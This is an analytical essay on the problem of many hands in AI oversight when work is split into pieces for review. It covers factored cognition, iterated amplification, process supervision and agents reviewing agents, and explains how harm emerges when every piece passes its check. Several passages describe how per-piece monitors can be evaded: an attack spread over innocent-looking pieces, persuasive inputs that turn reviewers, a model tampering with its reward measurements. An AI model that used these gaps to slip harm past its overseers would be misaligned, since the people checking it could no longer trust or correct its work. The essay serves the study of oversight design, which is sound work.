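# Distributed responsibility and emergent harm when AI work is checked in pieces

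## The problem of many hands and why it arises for AI oversight

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Political theorists first described it in government, and it has since appeared in writing on companies, engineering and computing. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because of a method called task decomposition oversight in this report, in which people split an AI system's work into pieces small enough for a person, or a trusted helper such as another AI model, to check. People can use this method when the work may be too large for anyone to read and judge as a whole, such as a program of several hundred thousand lines or a plan for reorganising a hospital.

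The planner, who may be a person or a model, decides how to divide the work. A reviewer checks one piece and sees little or nothing of the rest. An integrator combines the approved pieces into the final result. One person may fill two of these roles, a model may fill any of them, and in a hurried project the integrator may do little more than put the pieces into use side by side. Every such arrangement raises the question of who notices harm in the whole, and who is responsible for it, when someone approved each piece and no one in the chain intended the harm. A model that deliberately spreads an attack over several innocent-looking pieces raises further problems.

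### From public officials to software

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern government's decisions and policies, which makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Philosophers who wrote about the ethics of public office in the 1970s had tended to picture a single leader weighing a dilemma alone. Thompson rejected the usual solutions, which were to hold whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to spread responsibility over the group, because he held that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly.

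Decades later Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, conceded that this approach has limits. Even if we find everyone who made a mistake in an oil spill or a bank failure and blame each of them fully, the total blame will still fall short of the damage. Those disasters at least involved individual mistakes. Oversight by task decomposition can produce a harder case, in which every reviewer did the job properly and there is almost no individual fault to add up.

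Thompson's wording leaves open whether a responsible person exists and is merely hard to identify. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use a stricter definition in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they speak of the problem only where one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. The difference matters in practice because better records of who did what will help to find a responsible person only if one exists.

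The stricter definition also requires a collective that can bear responsibility, and a set of reviewers may not be one. The staff of an AI company form an organised group. Freelance reviewers who work alongside models and never meet look more like what van de Poel and his co-authors call an occasional collection, a set of people who have no common aim but might still reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid harm.

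Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to computing in 1996. She returned to it as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which sets out the four levels she had distinguished:

- Companies and other institutions produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions.
- Within an institution, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and they often rely on further software from outside.
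- The finished system interacts with other software systems, which may be unreliable or may fit badly with it.
- Software runs on hardware, and after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the code, in the physical machine or in the interface between them.

All four levels can operate at once. Splitting an AI system's work for review adds hands mainly at the first two levels, because the planner, reviewers and integrator each decide part of the outcome and none of them has to decide all of it. Combining the approved pieces resembles the third level, where each part may work alone but fail when combined with the others.

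In machine learning, a team that builds on a model trained elsewhere inherits choices about data and design that it never made. That model is also the work of many people, so the problem of many hands recurs within the components. Cooper and colleagues describe a dispute over how far a component's makers must state the limits of its proper use, and how far its users must make sure they stay within those limits. The same dispute can arise whenever someone hands over a finished piece of work. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms that arise from many people's work as a technical difficulty that people can address.

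Some philosophers attribute gaps in responsibility more to the machine than to the number of people involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control what a complex computer system does, the less they can reasonably be held responsible for it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues instead that these gaps often arise because engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users all contribute without a clear line of accountability connecting them. The second explanation is the better place to start for work that people check piece by piece, because the reviewer of each piece did have control over it and could have refused it.

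Matthias's worry applies again when models take over these roles. Cooper and colleagues, following Nissenbaum, hold that a computer can cause harm but cannot be blamed for it because it lacks moral agency. If they are right, replacing a human reviewer with a model removes one person from the chain who could be held responsible, and we then have to ask whether the people who put the model there are responsible.

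### Responsibility before and after the event

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something. Backward-looking responsibility means being properly subject to blame, or to demands for an explanation, after the event. A person can have either without the other. For example, a new safety officer has a duty to deal with hazards that other people created, but is not to blame for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) observes that most philosophers who discuss group responsibility mean the backward-looking kind. The forward-looking kind concerns what a group can be expected to do, regardless of blame, to remedy a harm and prevent it from recurring.

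Van de Poel and his co-authors divide the two kinds of responsibility further. The forward-looking senses are obligation, the duty just described, and virtue, a readiness to take on such duties willingly and with judgement. The backward-looking senses are accountability, blameworthiness and liability, which roughly mean having to explain oneself, deserving blame, and having to make good the damage. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel and his co-authors give a version of the problem of many hands for each of the five.

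In piece-by-piece checking, the backward-looking version of the problem appears after something has gone wrong. The reviewer can say that the piece was sound, the integrator that every piece was approved, and the planner that checking was other people's work. The forward-looking version exists beforehand if nobody has the job of examining the whole. It is more serious for oversight because the purpose of oversight is to prevent harm. Thompson remarks that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. He also argues that blame still matters because sanctions work as incentives, though they are less likely to work when people are punished for things they could not reasonably think they were responsible for. A reviewer who expects punishment for a harm that was invisible from the piece learns nothing about how to check pieces.

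Some evidence suggests that modular work weakens the sense of forward-looking responsibility among people who build AI. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia about questions from responsible-AI guidelines, such as how their systems might do harm. The engineers often did not see these questions as within their agency, capability or responsibility to address. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, and the finding may not apply to reviewers, whose job is to look for faults. Engineers may also have a duty that they disclaim, but a duty they do not recognise does little to prevent harm.

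### Not seeing a harm and not being responsible for it

The chain can fail in two distinct ways: no one notices a harm, or no one is responsible for it. The first is a failure of information, because the facts that would reveal the harm lie in different places and nobody brings them together. The second concerns who has a duty beforehand and who is to blame afterwards.

Suppose two specialists each prescribe a drug to the same patient. Either drug is safe alone, but together they cause bleeding. The pharmacist who fills both prescriptions is supposed to check for dangerous combinations but forgets. Although no one noticed the danger, checking for it was clearly the pharmacist's job.

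In another case, an alley behind a row of houses belongs to no household, and the town does not maintain it. It freezes every winter. All the neighbours see the ice and walk around it, until a visitor slips and breaks a hip. The neighbours have all the information they need, but no one has a duty to salt the alley. Each neighbour may deserve a little reproach for not bothering, but no more than that.

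The remedies differ too. A screen that shows the two prescriptions side by side would have helped the pharmacist, but a clearer job description would not have. In the alley, a rota would help where a better view of the ice would not.

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not dispute the cruiser's identification. Their captains believed that the cruiser's advanced defence system gave its crew information they lacked, so they assumed that someone better placed had already done the checking. A reviewer who knows that other reviewers are at work can easily make the same assumption.

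The two failures also reinforce each other. Most philosophical accounts make responsibility depend on at least three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, an ability to know the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Having many hands involved makes the causal connection unclear. A narrow view of the work weakens the knowledge condition, because we tend to excuse people who could not have known that their actions would lead to harm. So no reviewer may be responsible for a harm that none of them could see. Unclear responsibility also makes harm harder to notice, since people seldom look for dangers that are nobody's responsibility.

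A reviewer who sees one piece is usually also far from the people the finished work will affect. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, describe a "bureaucratic distance" that arises when a person's act is a small part of a long process, and they count the problem of many hands among its forms. They grant that distance makes favouritism less likely and common standards easier to keep. It likewise lets reviewers judge a piece without caring whose project it serves, but they may never picture the people affected by the work.

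### Emergent harm and ordinary mistakes

Harm can get past reviewers because the work was split up or because a reviewer was careless. To tell these cases apart, we need to distinguish a local check, which uses only what is visible in one piece, from a whole-level check, which examines the combined result and its effects. Harm is emergent when the combined result causes it even though every piece passed a sound local check.

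Suppose a city has an AI system redesign the yearly renewal of a housing benefit, and the planner divides the work into a letter, a form and a rule for closing files. The letter gives tenants 21 days to reply. Its reviewer confirms that the text is clear and the law requires only 14. The form requires a certificate from the tenant's employer. Its reviewer confirms that the city may ask for one and knows that employers take about a month to issue it, but cannot see the deadline. The rule closes any file that is incomplete when the deadline passes, and its reviewer confirms that the software does this. The integrator tests that the parts run together without errors. Tenants who are entitled to the benefit then lose it because they cannot get the certificate in time.

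If the letter had given the wrong date, that would have been an ordinary mistake that its reviewer should have caught. Here the harm comes from how a deadline in one piece, a requirement in another and a penalty in the last interact. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* describes a similar difficulty alongside the problem of many hands, in which a large and complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. Emergent harm is narrower, because it also requires that the checks on the pieces were sound.

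One could object that the check was not sound, because the reviewer of the form should have asked how long tenants would have to reply. If the reviewer's instructions or ordinary competence call for that question, the objection is right and the harm came from a reviewer's mistake. The boundary between a mistake and an emergent harm therefore depends on what one can fairly demand of someone who sees only one piece. If reviewers must foresee every use of their piece, they have to check the whole without the material to do it. If the standard is too low, any sloppy approval can be excused as bad luck in how the pieces combined.

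The integrator and the planner may also share responsibility. The integrator examined the combined result, but only to check whether it ran, which could not show what would happen to tenants. The planner had put the deadline and the certificate into different pieces. If the letter and the form had been kept together, one reviewer would have seen both numbers.

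## How work is split so that people can check it

In the housing-benefit example, the planner separated the deadline from the certificate, and nobody reviewed that decision. Every scheme for checking work in pieces depends on decisions about what to separate. The main schemes come from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and they differ mostly in how much of the task each person sees.

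### One task from question to recommendation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of a city asking an AI system which of two public transport designs is better, because the usual ways of training a model work badly on this question. Training a model to imitate human opinions about transit reproduces the faults in those opinions, and training it on how transit systems perform means waiting about ten years for each new result.

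The planner reads the question, and perhaps an outline of the two designs, and writes sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. These questions are still too large, so the planner splits them again. It divides the question of usefulness into which riders each design serves badly, how many people will use it, and how long they will wait. After another round or two, a question is small enough to answer from a few pages, such as how long riders at the northern terminus would wait on a Sunday under the first design.

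A worker, today usually a model, receives that question and the Sunday timetable. The worker doesn't need to know that the city is choosing between two designs, or that someone else is estimating the cost of maintaining the northern line. The reviewer receives the question, the answer and the timetable, and confirms that the wait is twenty minutes. The reviewer cannot tell from this piece of work whether the wait will determine which design the city chooses or have little effect once it is averaged with other figures.

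The integrator receives the approved answers, often without the evidence behind them, and turns them into a recommendation. Christiano and colleagues point out that this step requires value judgements, such as how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. A person could therefore approve every fact and still object to the conclusion. A large task needs an integrator at each level. One integrator combines the waiting times into a verdict on usefulness, and the next one up may see only that verdict.

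In their own version, one human writes the sub-questions and combines the answers. There is no separate reviewer, and the human checks the sub-answers only by deciding how to interpret them.

### The early designs

In a 2018 talk, the research non-profit Ought presented an especially strict design called factored cognition. A person receives a question in an isolated workspace and has a short time, such as 15 minutes, to make progress on it. They can answer it or write sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces, forming a tree of questions and answers. Only these questions and answers pass between workspaces. When the material is too long to include, such as a whole book, people pass along a pointer to it, which they can do without reading the material. Someone may even apply an instruction to every item on a list without knowing what the instruction or the items are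 about.

Paul Christiano, first author of the transit example, had described a related, idealised design in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh in effect consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but he offered it as a precise way to define a person's enlightened judgement. He was unsure whether the versions people could build would still reflect what the person thinks.

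Iterated amplification is a training method that tries to approximate such a tree with a manageable amount of work. A human expert *H* receives a question *Q* and breaks it into sub-questions. Copies of the current model, *X*, answer them, and *H* uses their answers to write an answer, *A*, to the original question. The researchers then train *X* to produce *A* directly from *Q*. The improved *X* answers the next round of sub-questions, so *H* can handle harder questions. If every question has two sub-questions, *n* rounds approximate a tree of roughly 2ⁿ workspaces.

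*H* does little of this work directly. A second model learns to imitate how *H* chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and this imitator produces the examples from which *X* learns. So a model already did much of the planning and combining in the 2018 design. The tree of sub-questions is also used only in training. The finished model answers in one step, perhaps by a quite different method, so if one of its answers does harm, there are no approved sub-answers behind it for people to inspect. Christiano and colleagues tried the method only on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split real tasks.

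Process supervision judges the steps a system takes to reach a result, while outcome supervision judges the result. Ought (2022) illustrates the difference with a system that advises on business decisions. Outcome supervision would reward the system when its advice leads to high returns. Process supervision would train it to suggest actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

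The case for judging steps is that results are often unavailable or easy to game. We cannot wait decades to learn whether a policy worked before we train the next AI adviser, and a capable system rewarded for good-looking results might learn to tamper with the measurements. Ought observes that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model reached more correct final answers when rewarded for each correct step of a solution than when rewarded only for the final answer.

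Process supervision can let a checker see more than one step, whereas factored cognition requires a narrow view. Someone who checks one line of a proof, for example, can usually read the lines above it. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a newer name for the idea is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training pushes the model to do well only at the current step, but the person who approves the step may consider where it leads. To do that, the person needs to know a good deal about the rest of the task.

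Process supervision governs what people reward in training, and they can still examine the finished result for harm. But a team that trusts its process has less reason to do so. Ought also expected strong pressure away from process supervision, because a team can nearly always improve a chosen measure by training all the components together. The components may then lose their separate meanings, in which case a reviewer can't judge them one at a time.

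### Why reviewers see so little

Pieces of work are isolated partly because people have limited time and a model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), researchers in 2021 had a version of GPT-3 summarise entire books by splitting the task, because the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

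Another of Ought's reasons was that if every workspace is isolated and short-lived, nobody builds up private knowledge that shapes the answer without appearing in the record. Any bad outcome would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought thought this was a much better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody can see, but far from a guarantee of good behaviour. The tenants in the housing example lost their benefit through such a series of endorsed steps.

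Christiano made the most ambitious argument for isolation, with a goal he called security amplification. He worried about attacks, his term for any input that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that convinces them to sabotage the project. Showing the argument to ten copies of the same person does not help, because it will convince all ten. Splitting it up might help if no fragment is persuasive by itself.

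Suppose we can measure how complex an input is, and let *a* be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. If the group can break every question into pieces less complex than *a*, no member sees a working attack. An attacker then has to find something that still works after the group has split it up, which should be harder. We can repeat this by building a group out of such groups. Christiano suggested measuring a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to be picked by a certain random process, though he expected others to find a better definition.

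The pieces may have to be tiny. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 100 million possible inputs would contain no attack that would work on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases. A reviewer who sees only two words at a time is hard to mislead but can't tell what the document is about.

Christiano acknowledged this cost. He wrote that the translation gets worse if no translator may look at a whole sentence, and that after enough splitting the group may know no French at all and have to rely on a dictionary. Ought had a similar worry about a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters already has the concepts and habits they teach. A series of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to write these out for one another, and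 Ought did not see clearly how they could.

Christiano also saw that a group can behave badly even if each member behaves well. One member might work out what the user wants, and another might work out which action best serves those wants. Each task is harmless by itself, but together they can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a faulty description of the user's wishes. He later added that his particular procedure for splitting questions could not work alone, though he still found the general approach plausible.

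Isolation therefore protects best against someone who is trying to mislead the reviewers. It protects less against harm that nobody intends, yet the group loses just as much context. A clean record and reviewers who are new to the work are still useful, but they do not require everyone in the chain to see only a fragment. Someone could read the whole after the isolated reviewers have finished.

### What has to hold for approval to carry over

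Approval of the pieces shows that the whole is acceptable only under three assumptions:

- **Each piece is checkable.** A reviewer who sees only that piece can tell whether it is right.
- **The combining step is checkable.** Someone can tell whether the final result follows from the approved pieces.
- **The split leaves nothing out.** Everything on which the quality of the whole depends, including how the pieces affect one another, comes up either in some piece or in the combining step.

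A formal proof comes close to meeting all of them. Each line follows from earlier lines by a known rule, and nothing outside the lines affects whether the proof is valid. Most work that a city or company would give to an AI system meets them less fully.

Christiano and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. They say an improvement of 10 per cent would be enough. That works for training, since the next round starts from a slightly better model, but it isn't enough for approving the work. A transit recommendation can be 10 per cent better than a single model's and still leave the hospital's night staff without a way home.

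In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine how well such assumptions hold when AI agents do safety research. They set aside deliberate sabotage, so their concern is close to the one here. They argue that existing methods assume one person can judge each sub-task clearly and correctly, but some sub-tasks are matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Deciding which riders a transit design serves badly is probably one of these. They accept that splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true.

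Small error rates also add up. If reviewers judge each piece correctly 99 times in 100, and their errors are independent, the chance that they judge all of a hundred pieces correctly is about 37 per cent. These would be ordinary mistakes rather than emergent harm, but they limit how much confidence a long series of approvals can justify.

Combining the answers is hard for a different reason. Bowkis and colleagues note that most methods assume the answers are easy to combine, but in safety research each answer is an estimate and the uncertainties overlap. In the transit case, forecasts of ridership and fare income may both rest on one projection of the city's population. An integrator who counts them as two separate reasons to build the larger system will be too confident, even if both forecasts are sound given what the forecasters knew.

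An omission in the split is the hardest fault to find, because reviewers check answers, and a question nobody asked has no answer to check. In the housing example, none of the pieces covered whether a tenant could get the certificate before the deadline. One remedy is to check the split itself. Ought notes that task decomposition is a sub-task too, and in the 2018 talk it proposed that people first ask which approach to take and then carry it out. But whoever reviews the plan has to understand enough of the task to notice what is missing, and isolation was supposed to make such a person unnecessary.

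### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the planner was often a model. In June of that year Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent, a model that uses software tools in a loop, plans a search and starts several other agents. According to passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, these agents search in parallel, each with its own context window, and condense what they find for the lead agent. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in popular programming tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A main agent splits the task as it works, and sub-agents do the pieces in isolation and return short summaries. The main agent is both planner and integrator, and it relies on the sub-agents' own accounts of their work when it combines the results.

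The planner also decides what information each worker gets. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checkable proofs in which a sub-agent cannot see the main agent's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files it receives. The main agent may include or omit a list of statements already known to be false.

Such narrow views are a design choice. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the model in charge of each sub-task also receives the original task, a description of the larger sub-tasks that contain its own, and summaries of the earlier results its sub-task depends on. This gives it a better chance of noticing that its piece does not serve the overall purpose. But it still starts without the results of pieces its own does not depend on, and in the housing example the letter and the form could easily have looked independent.

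When a model plans how to split a task, it may skip necessary sub-tasks or add irrelevant ones, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of ways to get better answers by using more computation. A person can instead set the steps in advance, which makes the work more predictable, but a fixed list cannot adapt to an unusual case. As a compromise, many systems have a person write the outline and a model fill in the details.

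Even a competent model may split work for reasons unrelated to checking. To measure how well models delegate, Ding and colleagues wrote an ideal plan for each of 166 work tasks. They aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep bulky searches out of the main agent's context. By that standard, 77 of the tasks needed no sub-agents. These goals are sensible, but they give a planner no reason to keep together pieces that one reviewer should see side by side.

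Other models now do much of the checking too, most clearly in programming. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Human review was optional, and over time the team handed almost all reviewing to agents. The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and judged the outcomes. This reverses the division of labour that Ought had hoped for, since people here check results and leave the steps to models. Someone does see the finished product, but they can catch only the faults that show up in use.

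The OpenAI team is an extreme case, but the practice is spreading. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14 per cent said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

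Reviewers of this kind may share blind spots with the workers. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the software developer paddo, describes how Anthropic checks the code of its own programming tool, most of which its model Claude writes. A copy of Claude reviews each change in a fresh context, several agents hunt for bugs, and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent, though a team undoes a change only after noticing a problem. When paddo had a different model look at 51 changes that Claude had already passed, it found serious bugs in 29 of them. One developer's logs can't establish a general rate, but they fit the warning in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that using AI to verify AI can raise the measured amount of oversight while the errors of worker and checker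 become more alike.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that programmers learned how a system fitted together by reading one another's changes, although nobody had planned it that way. No single approval recorded this knowledge. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. If a team stops reading the code, fewer people can tell when two changes that are sound separately would clash.

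*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, explicitly as opinion, that people check the decisions and contracts that changes must satisfy instead of trying to judge every change. These decisions and contracts are short and stable, and there are far fewer of them than there are changes. For example, a city could adopt a rule that applicants must have enough time to obtain every document a form requires. A program could then test the letter and the form together against that rule, but this would protect tenants only if someone had thought to write the rule.

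## How harm arises when every piece is approved

The cause of emergent harm is easiest to see in an invented example with simple numbers.

### Six changes to a water plant

A plant's water contains 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/l) of a contaminant, and the legal limit is 2.0. An AI system proposes six changes to cut costs, such as a cheaper filter and a new pipe coating, and each would add 0.3 mg/l. A different reviewer checks each change. The reviewers all know that the level can rise by 1.2 mg/l before it reaches the limit. They approve any change that adds less than 0.4 mg/l, which seems cautious because each change then uses less than a third of that margin. All six changes pass, the plant makes them, and the level reaches 0.8 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.6 mg/l.

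A threshold low enough to keep the combined level safe would also block safe changes. If the reviewers had known that there were six changes, they could have divided the remaining room equally and allowed each change 0.2 mg/l, which would have kept the level at or below 2.0. But that rule would also refuse a change of 0.5 even if it were the only one proposed and would raise the level only to 1.3. It would also refuse all six of the actual changes, although the plant could safely make any four of them.

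Unequal budgets help only a little. The planner could allow 0.5 for one change and 0.14 for each of the other five, but would have to know beforehand which change needed more.

An equal budget for each change rules out many safe combinations. With two changes, the safe pairs of increases fill a triangle on a graph, and a budget of 0.6 each allows only the pairs in a square with half the triangle's area. With six changes, an equal budget allows 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5 per cent, of the safe combinations, and no other fixed division of the room allows more. This share shrinks quickly as the number of changes grows. Real proposals won't be spread evenly over the safe combinations, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

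### Why separate tests admit harm or refuse safe work

The same difficulty arises when pieces combine in ways other than addition. Let *A*₁ be the set of versions of the first piece that its reviewer would approve, *A*₂ the same for the second piece, and so on. If the whole passes whenever each piece passes its own test, the approved wholes are all the combinations that take one approved version of each piece. This set is called a product and written *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ. Let *S* be the set of wholes that are actually safe. If *S* is not a product of this kind, any set of tests will approve some harmful wholes or reject some safe ones.

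Suppose two changes are harmful only together, and reviewers approve every change that passes as safe on its own. Each change is safe alone, so its reviewer must approve it. Both changes then go through, and together they cause the harm. To prevent it, at least one reviewer has to refuse a change that would have been safe alone. The reviewers' skill makes no difference, because the proof covers any test that uses only the reviewer's own piece.

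Separate tests can work perfectly when the safe set is a product, meaning that a combination of pieces is safe exactly when each piece meets its own limit. For example, if six plants discharge into six unconnected rivers, each with its own limit, no one needs to add up the discharges.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a version of this result for AI agents. They imagine senders that each transmit one fixed number, and receivers that each run a dangerous program if they receive their own number and otherwise stop. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1. A list of certified agents that allows every safe pair must therefore include all four, but then it also allows the dangerous pairing of sender 1 with receiver 1.

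Franco and Gershenson count such a receiver as safe because it does nothing when it runs alone. A strict reviewer might call it defective from the start, since it contains a dangerous program that runs when triggered. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simpler example that avoids this objection. Two agents have one harmless capability each, and a forbidden result becomes possible only when both capabilities are present. Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

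The conditions for the problem seem to be common. Spera, whose method is the subject of a provisional patent, examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools. In 42.6 per cent of them, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so this figure is not a rate of harm. Spera goes too far in claiming that designing the components better cannot fix the problem. A budget of 0.2 fixes it at the water plant, although it also blocks safe changes.

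### Four routes to emergent harm

The harm at the water plant came from accumulation, in which each piece adds a little of the same thing and harm begins when the total crosses a threshold. A hospital could exhaust its nurses in the same way if six departments each asked them for ten more minutes of paperwork a day. Budgets work well against this kind of harm because each reviewer can measure how much their piece adds.

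Harm can also come from combining different kinds of pieces. For example, a clinic might publish a table about 101 patients, with one column for smoking and another for drinking. Fifty patients smoke but don't drink, fifty drink but don't smoke, and one does neither. The reviewer of the smoking column sees 50 smokers and 51 non-smokers, and correctly concludes that the column identifies nobody. The reviewer of the drinking column finds the same. But in the joined table, anyone who knows that a particular patient neither smokes nor drinks can find that patient's row. The pattern comes from *Statistical anonymity* (2022), which also suggests that when the separate columns protect people well, only a small share of them lose their anonymity in the joined table. Someone who spot-checks a few rows of the finished table would probably miss those patients' rows.

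Ganta (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, found the problem in experiments with data that several organisations had anonymised separately. When their data covered some of the same people, combining the releases could breach those people's privacy. Ganta also points to differential privacy as a remedy. It adds randomness to what an organisation publishes and provably withstands such combinations, so each organisation can design its release without keeping track of the others. The published figures become less exact, which is the sort of loss we would expect from the product-set argument.

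Harm can arise by omission, when no one is assigned a necessary task. Suppose an AI system plans a dental practice's move to new booking software. It assigns the tasks of copying appointments, training receptionists and shutting down the old software, and reviewers approve each one. But the old software also phoned elderly patients the day before their appointments. No one is assigned to replace the calls, and some patients miss treatment. Checking the three tasks more strictly would not help unless the reviewer of the shutdown happened to ask what else the old software did.

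A planner can also overlook a connection between two pieces, so that nobody is assigned to check it. In *Compositional Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby warns of components that interact only through the machinery they control. A heating controller and a ventilation controller may never exchange a signal, yet each changes the temperature the other responds to.

The remaining route to harm depends on meaning, because a true statement can mislead readers who lack some other fact. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of someone who has never played. The order of true statements also matters. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. If a retelling puts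 the outing before the violence, Amy seems to have provoked it, although each statement is still true.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately created such misleading versions, and a program that checked one fact at a time did no better than chance at telling them from accurate ones. An integrator could produce one unintentionally by sorting approved statements by person instead of by date.

### Why more reliable reviewers do not help

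Ordinary mistakes also add up over a long chain of reviews, but they have a different remedy, since repeating each review can almost eliminate them. If each review is 99 per cent reliable, 200 independent reviews are all correct only about 13 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that several reviewers vote independently on each piece until one verdict leads by *k* votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that the right verdict wins as *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the probability that each reviewer is right. For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 2, the error rate for each piece falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that all 200 verdicts are correct rises to 98 per cent.

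Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their system made no errors in solving a version that takes more than a million moves. The puzzle suits the method because the solution is right whenever every move is right. They took the division into steps as given.

Having reviewers vote would not prevent the harm at the water plant. Even a thousand reviewers would agree that 0.3 is less than 0.4, and the level would still reach 2.6. Careless reviewers might have done better, because two mistaken refusals would have kept the water within the limit.

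### Making the whole one more task

A defender of task decomposition can reply that the planner should add a task, "Is the whole harmful?", and give it to another reviewer. This works well at the water plant because the extra reviewer needs only eight numbers (the six increases, the starting level and the limit) and does not have to understand filters or coatings.

The plant can divide this task among the existing reviewers. Each receives the total so far, adds the increase from the next change, and rejects that change if the new total exceeds 2.0. The first four changes pass and the fifth does not. The product-set argument no longer applies, because each test now depends on what the other reviewers have approved.

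But someone had to know that the contaminant mattered. Nobody can list in advance all the facts a reviewer will need to answer a question as broad as "Is the whole harmful?" In the housing-benefit example, the reviewer would have needed the deadline in the letter and the month that employers take to issue a certificate. Someone summarising the form without seeing the deadline might have left out the month as a minor detail. So the reviewer of the whole must either read everything, which may be impossible for the large tasks that people split, or rely on summaries by people who do not know which facts matter.

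A more capable reviewer can still miss harm if it sees only part of the work. Franco and Gershenson describe two agents whose steps are harmless separately but together amount to a dangerous program. A monitor that sees both steps has to do a hard calculation, and a more capable monitor may do better at it. But if each agent has its own monitor, even a perfect one will approve the step it sees.

Even a reviewer who sees everything may be unable to tell whether a group of agents is safe. Franco and Gershenson also prove that a group can be extremely hard to check even when each agent is simple enough to check completely. In the worst case, deciding whether the group will ever do something dangerous is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Ordinary projects may be much easier to check. Spera shows, for example, that if someone has already worked out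 which combinations of capabilities are dangerous, a reviewer can quickly compare a new group with that list, much as a pharmacist consults a table of drug interactions.

Computer scientists have studied an exact version of the problem of splitting a check of the whole among several people. In *Introduction to local certification*, Feuilloley (2019) considers a network of checkers who each see only their direct neighbours. If the network forms a line, all of them should accept it. If it forms a ring, at least one should raise an alarm. No rule achieves this when the checkers have no other information. Every checker in a ring sees two neighbours, just like a checker in the middle of a line, so a rule that raises an alarm in the ring will also raise a false alarm in some line.

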